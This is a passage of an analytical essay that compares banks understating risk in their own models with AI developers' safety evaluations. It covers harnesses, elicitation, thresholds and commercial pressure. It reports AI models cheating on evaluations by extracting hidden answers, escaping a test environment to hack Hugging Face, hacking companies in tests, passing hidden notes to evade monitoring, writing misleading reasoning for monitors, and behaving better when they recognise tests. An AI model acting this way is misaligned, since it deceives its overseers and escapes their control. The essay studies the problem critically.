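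The link was also stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and weaker for companies listed on a stock exchange, because outsiders know more about them. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), also reports that risk estimates were more sensitive to capital for large, risky and opaque loans. It found that the estimates of banks with little capital explained less of the variation in loan prices. Those banks apparently set prices using information that they left out of their risk estimates.

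Plosser and Santos show that banks short of capital reported less risk than other banks. They did not compare the estimates with later defaults, so the better-capitalised banks could have been overstating risk. The German study partly addresses this because it includes the defaults.

### How the choice of method lowers the figure

A bank can lower its reported risk by choosing how much past data to use. One common method, historical simulation, applies past market movements to the bank's current portfolio. With 250 days of data, the 99% value-at-risk is roughly the third-worst result. If the three worst results from the past year are losses of $30 million, $26 million and $22 million, the bank reports $22 million. If it adds the previous, more turbulent year, it reports roughly the fifth-worst of 500 results, which might be $40 million. The rules require at least one year of data, so both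 figures are acceptable.

Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, studied such choices at 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019. They looked at three:

| Choice | More cautious option | How much higher the reported risk was |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation method | Monte Carlo, which generates many random scenarios | 10% |
| Holding period | Calculate one day's risk and scale it up to ten | 13% |
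| Length of data | More than the required year | 50% |

The 10% and 13% are the researchers' most conservative estimates. The 50% is much less reliable because hardly any bank changed how far back its data went during the study. It therefore comes from comparing different banks, and banks that use more data may differ in other ways. Using more data can also make risk look lower early in a crisis, because the older data come from calm years.

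Banks with less equity were about 30% less likely to make the cautious choices, although the paper's introduction and results are inconsistent about which holding period these banks preferred. The looser options rarely led to penalties outside crises, because most banks had so few exceptions that a few more would not trigger one. An honest bank might choose historical simulation because it is simpler, so the method alone is not evidence that a bank meant to understate its risk, but the link with low equity is more suspicious. In the latest version of the paper, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) add that banks using a looser simulation method had higher actual market risk while reporting less of it.

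In Begley and colleagues' study, banks generally reported a higher value-at-risk after markets had been volatile, but those with little equity raised theirs less (p = 0.08).

Supervision seems to limit banks' choice of risk models. Mariathasan and colleagues found that the models of high-equity and low-equity banks were more alike where there were more supervisors per bank. Of the 252 supervisor-approved model changes they collected, about 60% reduced the capital required. A change that reduces capital may still be an improvement if the old model overstated the risk, as JPMorgan Chase claimed of its own in 2012.

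### Testing JPMorgan's defence

According to the Senate inquiry, Hagan's model halved the bank's value-at-risk figure from $132 million to $66 million. He defended it on the grounds that the old model had gone a year without an exception, a day when losses exceed the figure. At the 95% level used, an accurate model would have produced about 12 exceptions in a year, and the chance of none would be a few in a million if the days were independent. The old figure was almost certainly too high for that year's positions.

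But that doesn't justify cutting the figure in half. Suppose daily results followed a normal distribution and the old figure was 50% too high. The bank would have had about an 18% chance of a year without exceptions. Halving the figure would make it a quarter too low, and losses would exceed it on about 11 days in 100. The bank can't tell from a year without exceptions whether its figure is 50% or 100% too high, and the difference greatly affects the traders' limits.

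The timing is also hard to explain as a purely technical correction. A month earlier, the bank's chief executive and finance chief had ordered a cut in the office's capital needs because they wanted the portfolio shrunk in preparation for new Basel rules, according to Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014). The traders were also supposed to shrink it at low cost. The Senate report, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), says the bank also didn't have the approval it should have obtained from its regulator. When the portfolio broke other limits, managers mostly ignored the breach or raised the limit.

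JPMorgan withdrew the model in May 2012, after the losses became public. Four months later it revised its model again and lowered the whole bank's value-at-risk by 20%, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the inquiry. The bank had used at least four models for the portfolio since January 2012, according to a news report reposted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*. The bank said the latest change had hardly affected its average figures. Frequent changes make backtesting less useful, because a model used for only four months has a short record.

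### Floors, standard formulas and comparisons between banks

Defenders of internal models can point out that banks overstated their trading risk in most years, and that backtesting gives them a reason to do so. Regulators have kept some of the models but limited how much capital they can save. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a floor for credit and trading risk, under which a bank's own models may not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion.

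The floor prevents the largest reductions but allows smaller ones, so a bank whose accurate figure is $90 billion can still report $75 billion. A bank whose assets are safe enough to justify $60 billion loses part of the benefit of holding them, which restores some of the earlier incentive to prefer riskier loans.

The Basel Committee replaced internal models with one standard formula for operational risk, which includes losses from fraud and failed computer systems. In 2023 the US Federal Reserve proposed that large banks stop using their own models for loans as well, but keep them for trading. The committee's 2019 trading rules are based on *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst days, but banks still need value-at-risk for backtesting.

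Behn and colleagues favour simpler and more transparent rules. One simple rule, which some theorists recommend alongside risk-based requirements, requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, whatever their risk. A bank can't reduce that requirement by understating risk, but by itself the rule would again treat safe and risky loans alike.

Begley and colleagues propose keeping banks' internal models and comparing each bank's exceptions with those of other banks in the same quarter. This would avoid punishing a bank for a crisis that surprised everyone. They also suggest varying the penalty with the bank's capital, since banks with little capital have the most to gain from reporting a low risk figure.

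However, Plosser and Santos warn that comparing banks might lead a bank to report what it expects the others to report, even if it knows better. Mariathasan and colleagues note that banks' models have already become more alike, which makes the whole system more vulnerable to any risk that the shared approach misses.

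## Whether AI developers' safety evaluations understate danger

AI developers, like banks, measure the risks of their own products and choose many of the methods. Unlike banks, they also write most of the rules about what follows from a result. A regulator sets the formula that turns a bank's risk figure into a capital requirement, whereas an AI developer that finds a dangerous ability consults a policy that it wrote and can revise.

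A *safety framework* is a published policy that links test results to safeguards or to limits on release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems, or speed up AI development. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development for a Critical one.

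A developer's staff might test whether a new model could break into well-defended computers by building practice networks with hidden flaws, giving the model some tools and counting how often it gets in. They often switch off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such requests, because a criminal may find a way round them. Other tests check for behaviour such as cheating, deceiving people or attacking systems that nobody asked the model to touch. The developer compares the results with its framework, decides whether to release the model and publishes some of what it found.

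### What the developer tests

A developer can miss a danger because it has stopped looking for it. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its own policy, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it gave no reason. A shorter list may be sensible, since testers have limited time, but the published results then leave out whatever the developer dropped.

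The developer also chooses which version of a model to test. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked for these evaluations, Google first said that those of the older Gemini 3 Pro still applied. Google later said that it had run additional evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, the only safety results publicly available that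 week were for a different model. This doesn't show that the new model was more dangerous or that Google's unpublished tests were poor.

Even a test of the right model may not reflect how people use that model. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI suggested to reporters that developers' published tests may not have represented the conditions in which the models later caused trouble (Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*).

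### How hard testers try

*Elicitation* is the effort and tools that testers use to draw out what a model can do. Mistakes in elicitation usually make a model look less capable than it is, because a test can easily miss an ability when the model has poor tools or too little time, but will rarely show an ability that the model lacks. The main exceptions are cheating and questions whose answers the model saw in training. An honest evaluator in a hurry will therefore tend to understate what a model can do.

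How evaluators elicit a model's abilities can greatly change its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and a *harness* is the software that connects a model to them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one OpenAI model with two harnesses, on the same games and published on the same day. The Standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

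| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. Neither figure is biased. The lower one is better for comparing models from different developers, and the higher one shows what this model can do with the features its developer built for it.

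The games are also harmless. If they had been practice break-ins, and a framework had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 75%, an evaluator could have avoided those safeguards by choosing the Standard harness, while reporting every result truthfully. The higher score would have been the better guide to the danger, since a real attacker would use whichever set-up worked best.

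### How testers score the result

The non-profit METR (2026) had a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and the estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it did. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

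| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The shortest estimate is about a day and a half of work, and the longest is nearly seven working weeks. An example shows why scoring matters so much. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time and its horizon is below 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 40 hours. If the evaluator drops the four tasks where the model cheated, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly 40 hours.

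METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. It had settled on its usual method before it saw these results, so the low figure isn't a sign of bias. But if a framework had set a limit of 40 hours, a developer that wanted to stay below it could have picked the estimate in the first row and defended the choice as standard practice.

Whether to count cheating as success also depends on the danger being measured. Stealing an answer doesn't show that a model can write the software, so counting it as success would overstate the model's engineering skill. But a model that finds and exploits bugs in its test environment has shown some of the skill a hacker needs, and scoring the attempt only as a failure hides that.

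### Thresholds, time and publication

Safety frameworks often define their thresholds in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's description of Critical cyber capability, for example, refers to "many well-protected systems", so the evaluator has to decide how many and how well protected. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about where the thresholds are set, especially for cyber attacks, but credits OpenAI with covering the risk that a model misbehaves when the company uses it internally.

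Developers can also move a threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, the next threshold for AI research was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had promised that when a model reached this threshold, it would make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February 2026 version instead sets a single threshold, at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic had previously used this definition for a higher level. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to making the detailed case, although its new risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

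Where a framework does give a number, the developer may decide that it doesn't apply. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't cover coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. A developer aiming for the limit would produce a score just under it, but one score isn't enough to show that results bunch there. xAI may also have trained the model to lie less because of the rule.

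Testers with less time find fewer of a model's abilities. The Decoder mentioned reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Unnamed sources also told the press that the company ran many tests on earlier versions of models rather than the versions it released. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. Automated tests, which its framework combines with slower expert reviews, may have made up for some of the lost time. To know whether the shorter reviews missed anything, someone would have to test the same models again for longer.

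AI developers decide which of their evaluation results to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders who rely on public information can rarely tell whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding. Even an accurate result can mislead when people repeat it without the test conditions. After GPT-6 Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made the same mistake.

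### Why developers look harder at some low scores

Developers want high scores on the tests they use to advertise their models but low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score can lead to delays and expensive safeguards. Both kinds of test may measure the same skill, such as writing software.

OpenAI's response to GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much effort a developer can put into investigating a disappointing result. OpenAI's researchers write in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the score puzzled them because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. They studied its games and found that the harness deleted its private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves when the record grew too long. When they changed two settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3%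 to 38.3%. The change was reasonable because OpenAI's own products use those settings.

A low score on a weapons test would have been good news, so the staff would have had less reason to look for an error. If a developer investigates low scores only when they are disappointing, its tests will understate the danger even if it honestly reports every figure it publishes. The evaluator who repeated only the unwelcome heater tests made the same mistake.

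This doesn't show that OpenAI's danger tests used the worse settings. A company can apply what it learns about improving a model's performance for customers to its safety tests, and OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own coding harness. If a developer published the tools, settings and number of attempts it uses in each kind of test, comparing them would be a simple way to look for bias.

A good safety result on a test of behaviour is also good advertising, because customers want a model that stays within its instructions. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported results from a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The improvement may be real, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and used the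 result to promote the model. The zero score is also limited evidence, because a model that misbehaved in 3% of cases would still get through 100 runs without a lapse about one time in 20, and it might behave differently in another kind of task.

### Pressure on the people who decide

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, gave an unusually direct account of commercial pressure. The old policy committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Karnofsky wrote that this policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He added, as Gallagher also reports, that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

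Karnofsky's account of the pressure is valuable because he saw the decisions himself, though he was also defending a change he had promoted. His belief that the pressure did not distort the results is weaker evidence, because the agents valuing a company in the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman greatly underestimated how far their roles had swayed them.

The threshold model describes Anthropic's problem well. The prize V for staying below a threshold is what the developer would lose by crossing it. Suppose a pause would cost $5 billion and extra safeguards $100 million. If crossing the threshold leads to safeguards instead of a pause, V and the developer's incentive to understate the danger both fall by 98%.

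Anthropic's new policy drops the commitment to pause and introduces regular reports on the overall risk from its models. The main justification is that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still came to see the policy more favourably, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and because the old version already contained an escape clause. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. Under the new policy, Anthropic may therefore measure risk more honestly but act less on the results.

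OpenAI has also given itself more discretion over releases. Before April 2025 it had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The revised framework allows it to release a model rated High if it has suitable safeguards. This isn't necessarily a looser rule, since a model with dangerous abilities may present little risk if its safeguards work. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided the overall risk doesn't rise.

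In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had classed as High for cyber attacks. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards in case the model acted on its own against its users' wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. If they are right, OpenAI reported the danger accurately but avoided some of the safeguards its rating required, a failure that would not be found by looking only for altered test results.

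Legal penalties do little to counter commercial pressure. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a major model.

### What staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, is the broadest account so far of concern inside the two companies. It draws on conversations with more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the unreleased ones could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees with direct knowledge of the issue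 feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. After Anthropic's stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised not to give in to pressure from business or politicians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*.

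Two dozen sources show that the worry is more than one person's grievance, but not how common it is, because alarmed people have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. The sources also fear what executives will do with a warning, not that someone altered a result. They said that the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. If so, the tests had detected a danger, and the pressure would affect the decision to release the models and what the public learned about them.

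### Findings that hurt the developer

Developers sometimes publish bad results about their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before from a few days of tests. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as its first Critical model. It now believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

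The designation required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's efforts to strengthen monitoring and containment partly to these early results. OpenAI still launched Astra within days of the designation. The episode shows that a developer will report a danger even when doing so brings delay and expense. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would report if the result meant abandoning a product, and some critics think a frightening reputation helps to sell a model.

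OpenAI and Anthropic have both described serious failures in their own testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test, and its technical report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the models' actions. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that lacked the safety monitoring it uses on public versions.

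OpenAI could not have kept the whole incident secret, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. But outsiders could hardly have discovered on their own that OpenAI's monitoring had failed. OpenAI then said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months.

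These disclosures are evidence against the idea that developers suppress all unwelcome results, but they don't show how many such results stay private. A developer could be frank about one model and optimistic about another, just as an insurer may set aside too much for claims one year and too little the next.

### Whether anyone has measured a bias

The evidence that AI developers face commercial pressure is much stronger than the evidence that this pressure biases their safety evaluation results. Pressure can change a policy, a release date or a press statement without changing an evaluation score, and a score that indicates little danger may be correct.

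METR's work comes close to a backcheck, because an outside team examined the same model. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, although its own time-horizon estimates were too uncertain to settle the question. It relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the general trend in AI abilities. In its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. Both reports give some support to the view that expertise and outside scrutiny keep distortion small. But neither compares a developer's figure with an independent one for the same quantity, so neither measures how far the two differ.

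Both reports also needed OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the published text includes unflattering findings about cheating. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Comparing reported risks with outcomes is no easier. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that OpenAI's controls failed, but not that the company had understated the risk, because a label such as "High" isn't a probability. To make the comparison possible, developers would have to publish an estimated probability of such an escape for each of many tests.

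The same incident also shows that an evaluator with nothing to sell can be too optimistic. In June, METR called it a reassuring sign that OpenAI's monitoring had detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour. By then, the agents behind the July attack had been passing notes to one another for months. METR was discussing a more catastrophic kind of failure and had warned that future models might learn to evade the monitoring, but events in the following weeks showed that it had been too confident in that monitoring.

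Models themselves are another source of error. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about being evaluated, and Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading reasoning for the people monitoring them. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured risk will be too low however impartial the evaluator is. In the equation m = r + b + e, this is part of the honest error e, but it shifts every developer's results in the same direction. If models behaved worse in use than in tests, researchers could not attribute the whole difference to commercial pressure.

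A developer and an outside team could test the same model against the same threshold, with the same access and time, and each record its result before seeing the other's. This could separate the developer's bias from the effect of a model recognising tests, which should affect both teams alike. If neither team were biased, the outside team would find more danger in at least nine of ten such comparisons only about 1% of the time. A developer's bias should also be largest for models near a threshold.

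Such a study could still miss a bias. The outside team would know the model less well than the developer and might fail to draw out some of its abilities, so it could agree with a developer that had understated them. The study would also need many models, but each developer releases only a few a year that come near a threshold.

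## Whether AI developers overstate danger

In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too capable for general release. Only a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, could use it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to that too.

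A low danger score benefits a developer that wants to avoid delays and safeguards. Altman's remark implies that a high score can also benefit a developer, as over-reserving sometimes benefits insurers.

### What a frightening result can sell

A model that can break into well-defended computers can presumably also write a customer's software. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that if AI can destroy civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." He thinks developers' warnings about AI can be "both alarmist and advertising", though he doesn't claim that they are false or even calculated. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that the warnings also attract investment by making the developers' work seem supremely important.

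A warning may also make a developer's other claims more believable. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites studies going back to the 1940s in which people found an argument more persuasive if the person making it admitted its weaknesses. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares the warnings to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase that the former IBM engineer Gene Amdahl coined in the 1970s for aggressive marketing that makes customers nervous about buying from a rival. The comparison is imperfect, because AI developers are warning about their own products.

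In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, sees a routine he calls "Scare, hype, release." He notes that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the Mythos announcement and that the company put a similar model on general sale two months later. In 2019 OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-2 as too dangerous and later released it. Several of the people behind that decision went on to lead Anthropic.

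The June release is weak evidence that the April warning was false. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the public a model called Fable 5 and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Marcus mentions that Anthropic had added guardrails. In April the company had also described a project with other technology firms to secure their software before a wider release. If the danger was real and these measures reduced it, events would have looked much the same. The rise in valuation is also hard to interpret, because investors would pay more for a company with a much better model even without a warning. GPT-2 is a better example for Marcus, since no great harm followed its release, but a mistaken warning about an unfamiliar technology can be sincere.

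### Rules that cost rivals more

*Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks attacked Anthropic again in September 2026, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

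The economic argument is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If every developer had to buy a $5 million audit, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan column, argues that this is why Anthropic prefers audits to stricter product liability, which grows with the harm a product does. The column also warns of an approval process that depends on a model's size. But a rule that applied only to very large models would exempt most start-ups.

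Investors may favour the companies that seem most careful. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the leading developers were building "a wall or a moat" and giving safety as the reason, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. That makes it less likely that it invented this position for its stock market listing, though a commercial interest can also last for years.

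In the post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks tells the developers, "I don't see what you see in the lab," and he does not say that their test results are wrong. He also says that OpenAI and Anthropic face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already avoid unpredictable models. If he is right, a developer has sound business reasons to slow down when its models are dangerous, and its concern may not be a pretext.

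Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, told Associated Press that the companies want to set their own audit terms and choose particular evaluators, and are not asking for more oversight from the centre. Stosz works for an evaluation organisation, so he has an interest in the outcome. But a company that wanted strict rules mainly to hurt its rivals would have little reason to avoid a government tester, unless it also worried about its own results.

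### Leicht's argument about test results

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, explains how an accurate test can become publicity. He distinguishes what a model *can* do from what it is *likely* to do. Journalists and investors pay more attention to what it can do. Suppose a model deceives its users in 1 of 100 artificial scenarios. The headline would be that AI can deceive people, and it would be almost the same if the model had done so in 50. An evaluator therefore gets little extra attention for measuring how often the deception happens, although the risk depends on that frequency.

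AI developers have reason to publicise alarming results. A result showing that a model can scheme or plan an attack also suggests that the model is clever, which supports the developer's claim to be close to human-level AI. Developers also decide which outside evaluators get access and which findings appear in the *system card*, the document published with a new model. Leicht thinks they have used this power to publicise results that were "somewhat scary" but not bad enough to stop a release.

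He worries most about how this affects evaluators. If their findings repeatedly help launch products, people will suspect them of collaborating with the developers and take their results less seriously as a basis for law. Releasing a model despite an alarming result can further damage their credibility, because when nothing terrible happens, opponents of regulation can say that the evaluators raised a false alarm, even if the evaluators had only meant to warn about later models.

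Leicht wrote this when OpenAI's o1 model was new, and he offers reasoning rather than data. Researchers could test his claim by collecting every finding that outside evaluators sent to a developer and checking which ones the developer mentioned at launch. It would be good evidence for his claim if the developer mainly chose results that made the model look powerful and left out equally reliable ones that made it look clumsy.

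### What evaluators gain from alarm

Evaluators also need money and attention. METR says it is funded mostly by donations and has accepted no money from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free access to their models. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. Donors who fear a catastrophe may give more to an organisation that keeps finding signs of one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) leads with the finding that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started operating without human knowledge. That may have been METR's most important result, and if so, an organisation with no interest in alarming anyone would have led with it too.

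Other pressures favour reassuring results. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. Investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator whose sister's AI company offers him a lucrative job while he is assessing it. He fears losing both the job and future access, so he writes a favourable report. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) notes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

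The same funding can prompt accusations both of overstating danger and of reviewing a developer too favourably. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass, which Protos did not verify. Bass alleges that frightening stories about AI raise the value of Anthropic shares that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, gave to charity. He also alleges that this money helps to fund METR, which then reviews Anthropic favourably. Moskovitz says the shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR acknowledges donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Townhall, that fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor.

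These links show that METR has possible conflicts of interest, but not whether they lead it to overstate or understate danger. It has published alarming conclusions, but it also judged one OpenAI model low-risk and placed too much confidence in OpenAI's monitoring shortly before the Hugging Face attack. A better test would be to give the same records of a model's behaviour to evaluators with different kinds of funders, without naming the developer, and compare their conclusions.

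### What alarm costs a developer

Restricting Mythos meant turning away customers for two months. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Warnings also draw political hostility. Associated Press reports that President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", and *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he lashed out at Anthropic in September. Warnings may also put customers off. Fast Company cites an NBC poll from March 2026 in which 57% of respondents said that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and suggests that AI chief executives' pessimism is partly to blame.

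However, the developer that issues a warning doesn't bear all of this cost. Suppose a warning costs five developers $1 billion in lost sales, split equally. The one that issued it loses $200 million but gains $300 million because its model now seems the most powerful, so it ends up $100 million better off. A warning can therefore benefit one company even if it harms the industry. A pause or a withheld product is better evidence of real concern, since the company itself bears most of the loss.

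Some insiders have resigned over their concerns. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post that Serazio quotes that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that he still feared a catastrophe. But he thinks the companies' recent talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to prevent one.

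The departures of Coxon and Kokotajlo are good evidence that they mean what they say, but they could still be wrong. People who already fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and an allegiance effect could then strengthen that fear.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Some of the abilities Anthropic claimed for Mythos left evidence that others could check. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of severe security flaws in about a month. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash machines over a network. The model also combined several Linux flaws to take control of a computer. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that these OpenBSD and Linux flaws have since been patched.

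A patch is good evidence that a flaw existed, because the people who maintain the software have little reason to fix an imaginary one. It doesn't prove that the model found the flaw without help, and it provides little evidence of how many flaws the model found in total. When Anthropic made the announcement, 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and the company had not reported how many it had validated. If the total was 3,000, about 30 had been fixed. Independent experts could check a random sample of the rest and record how many flaws were real and how many an attacker could use.

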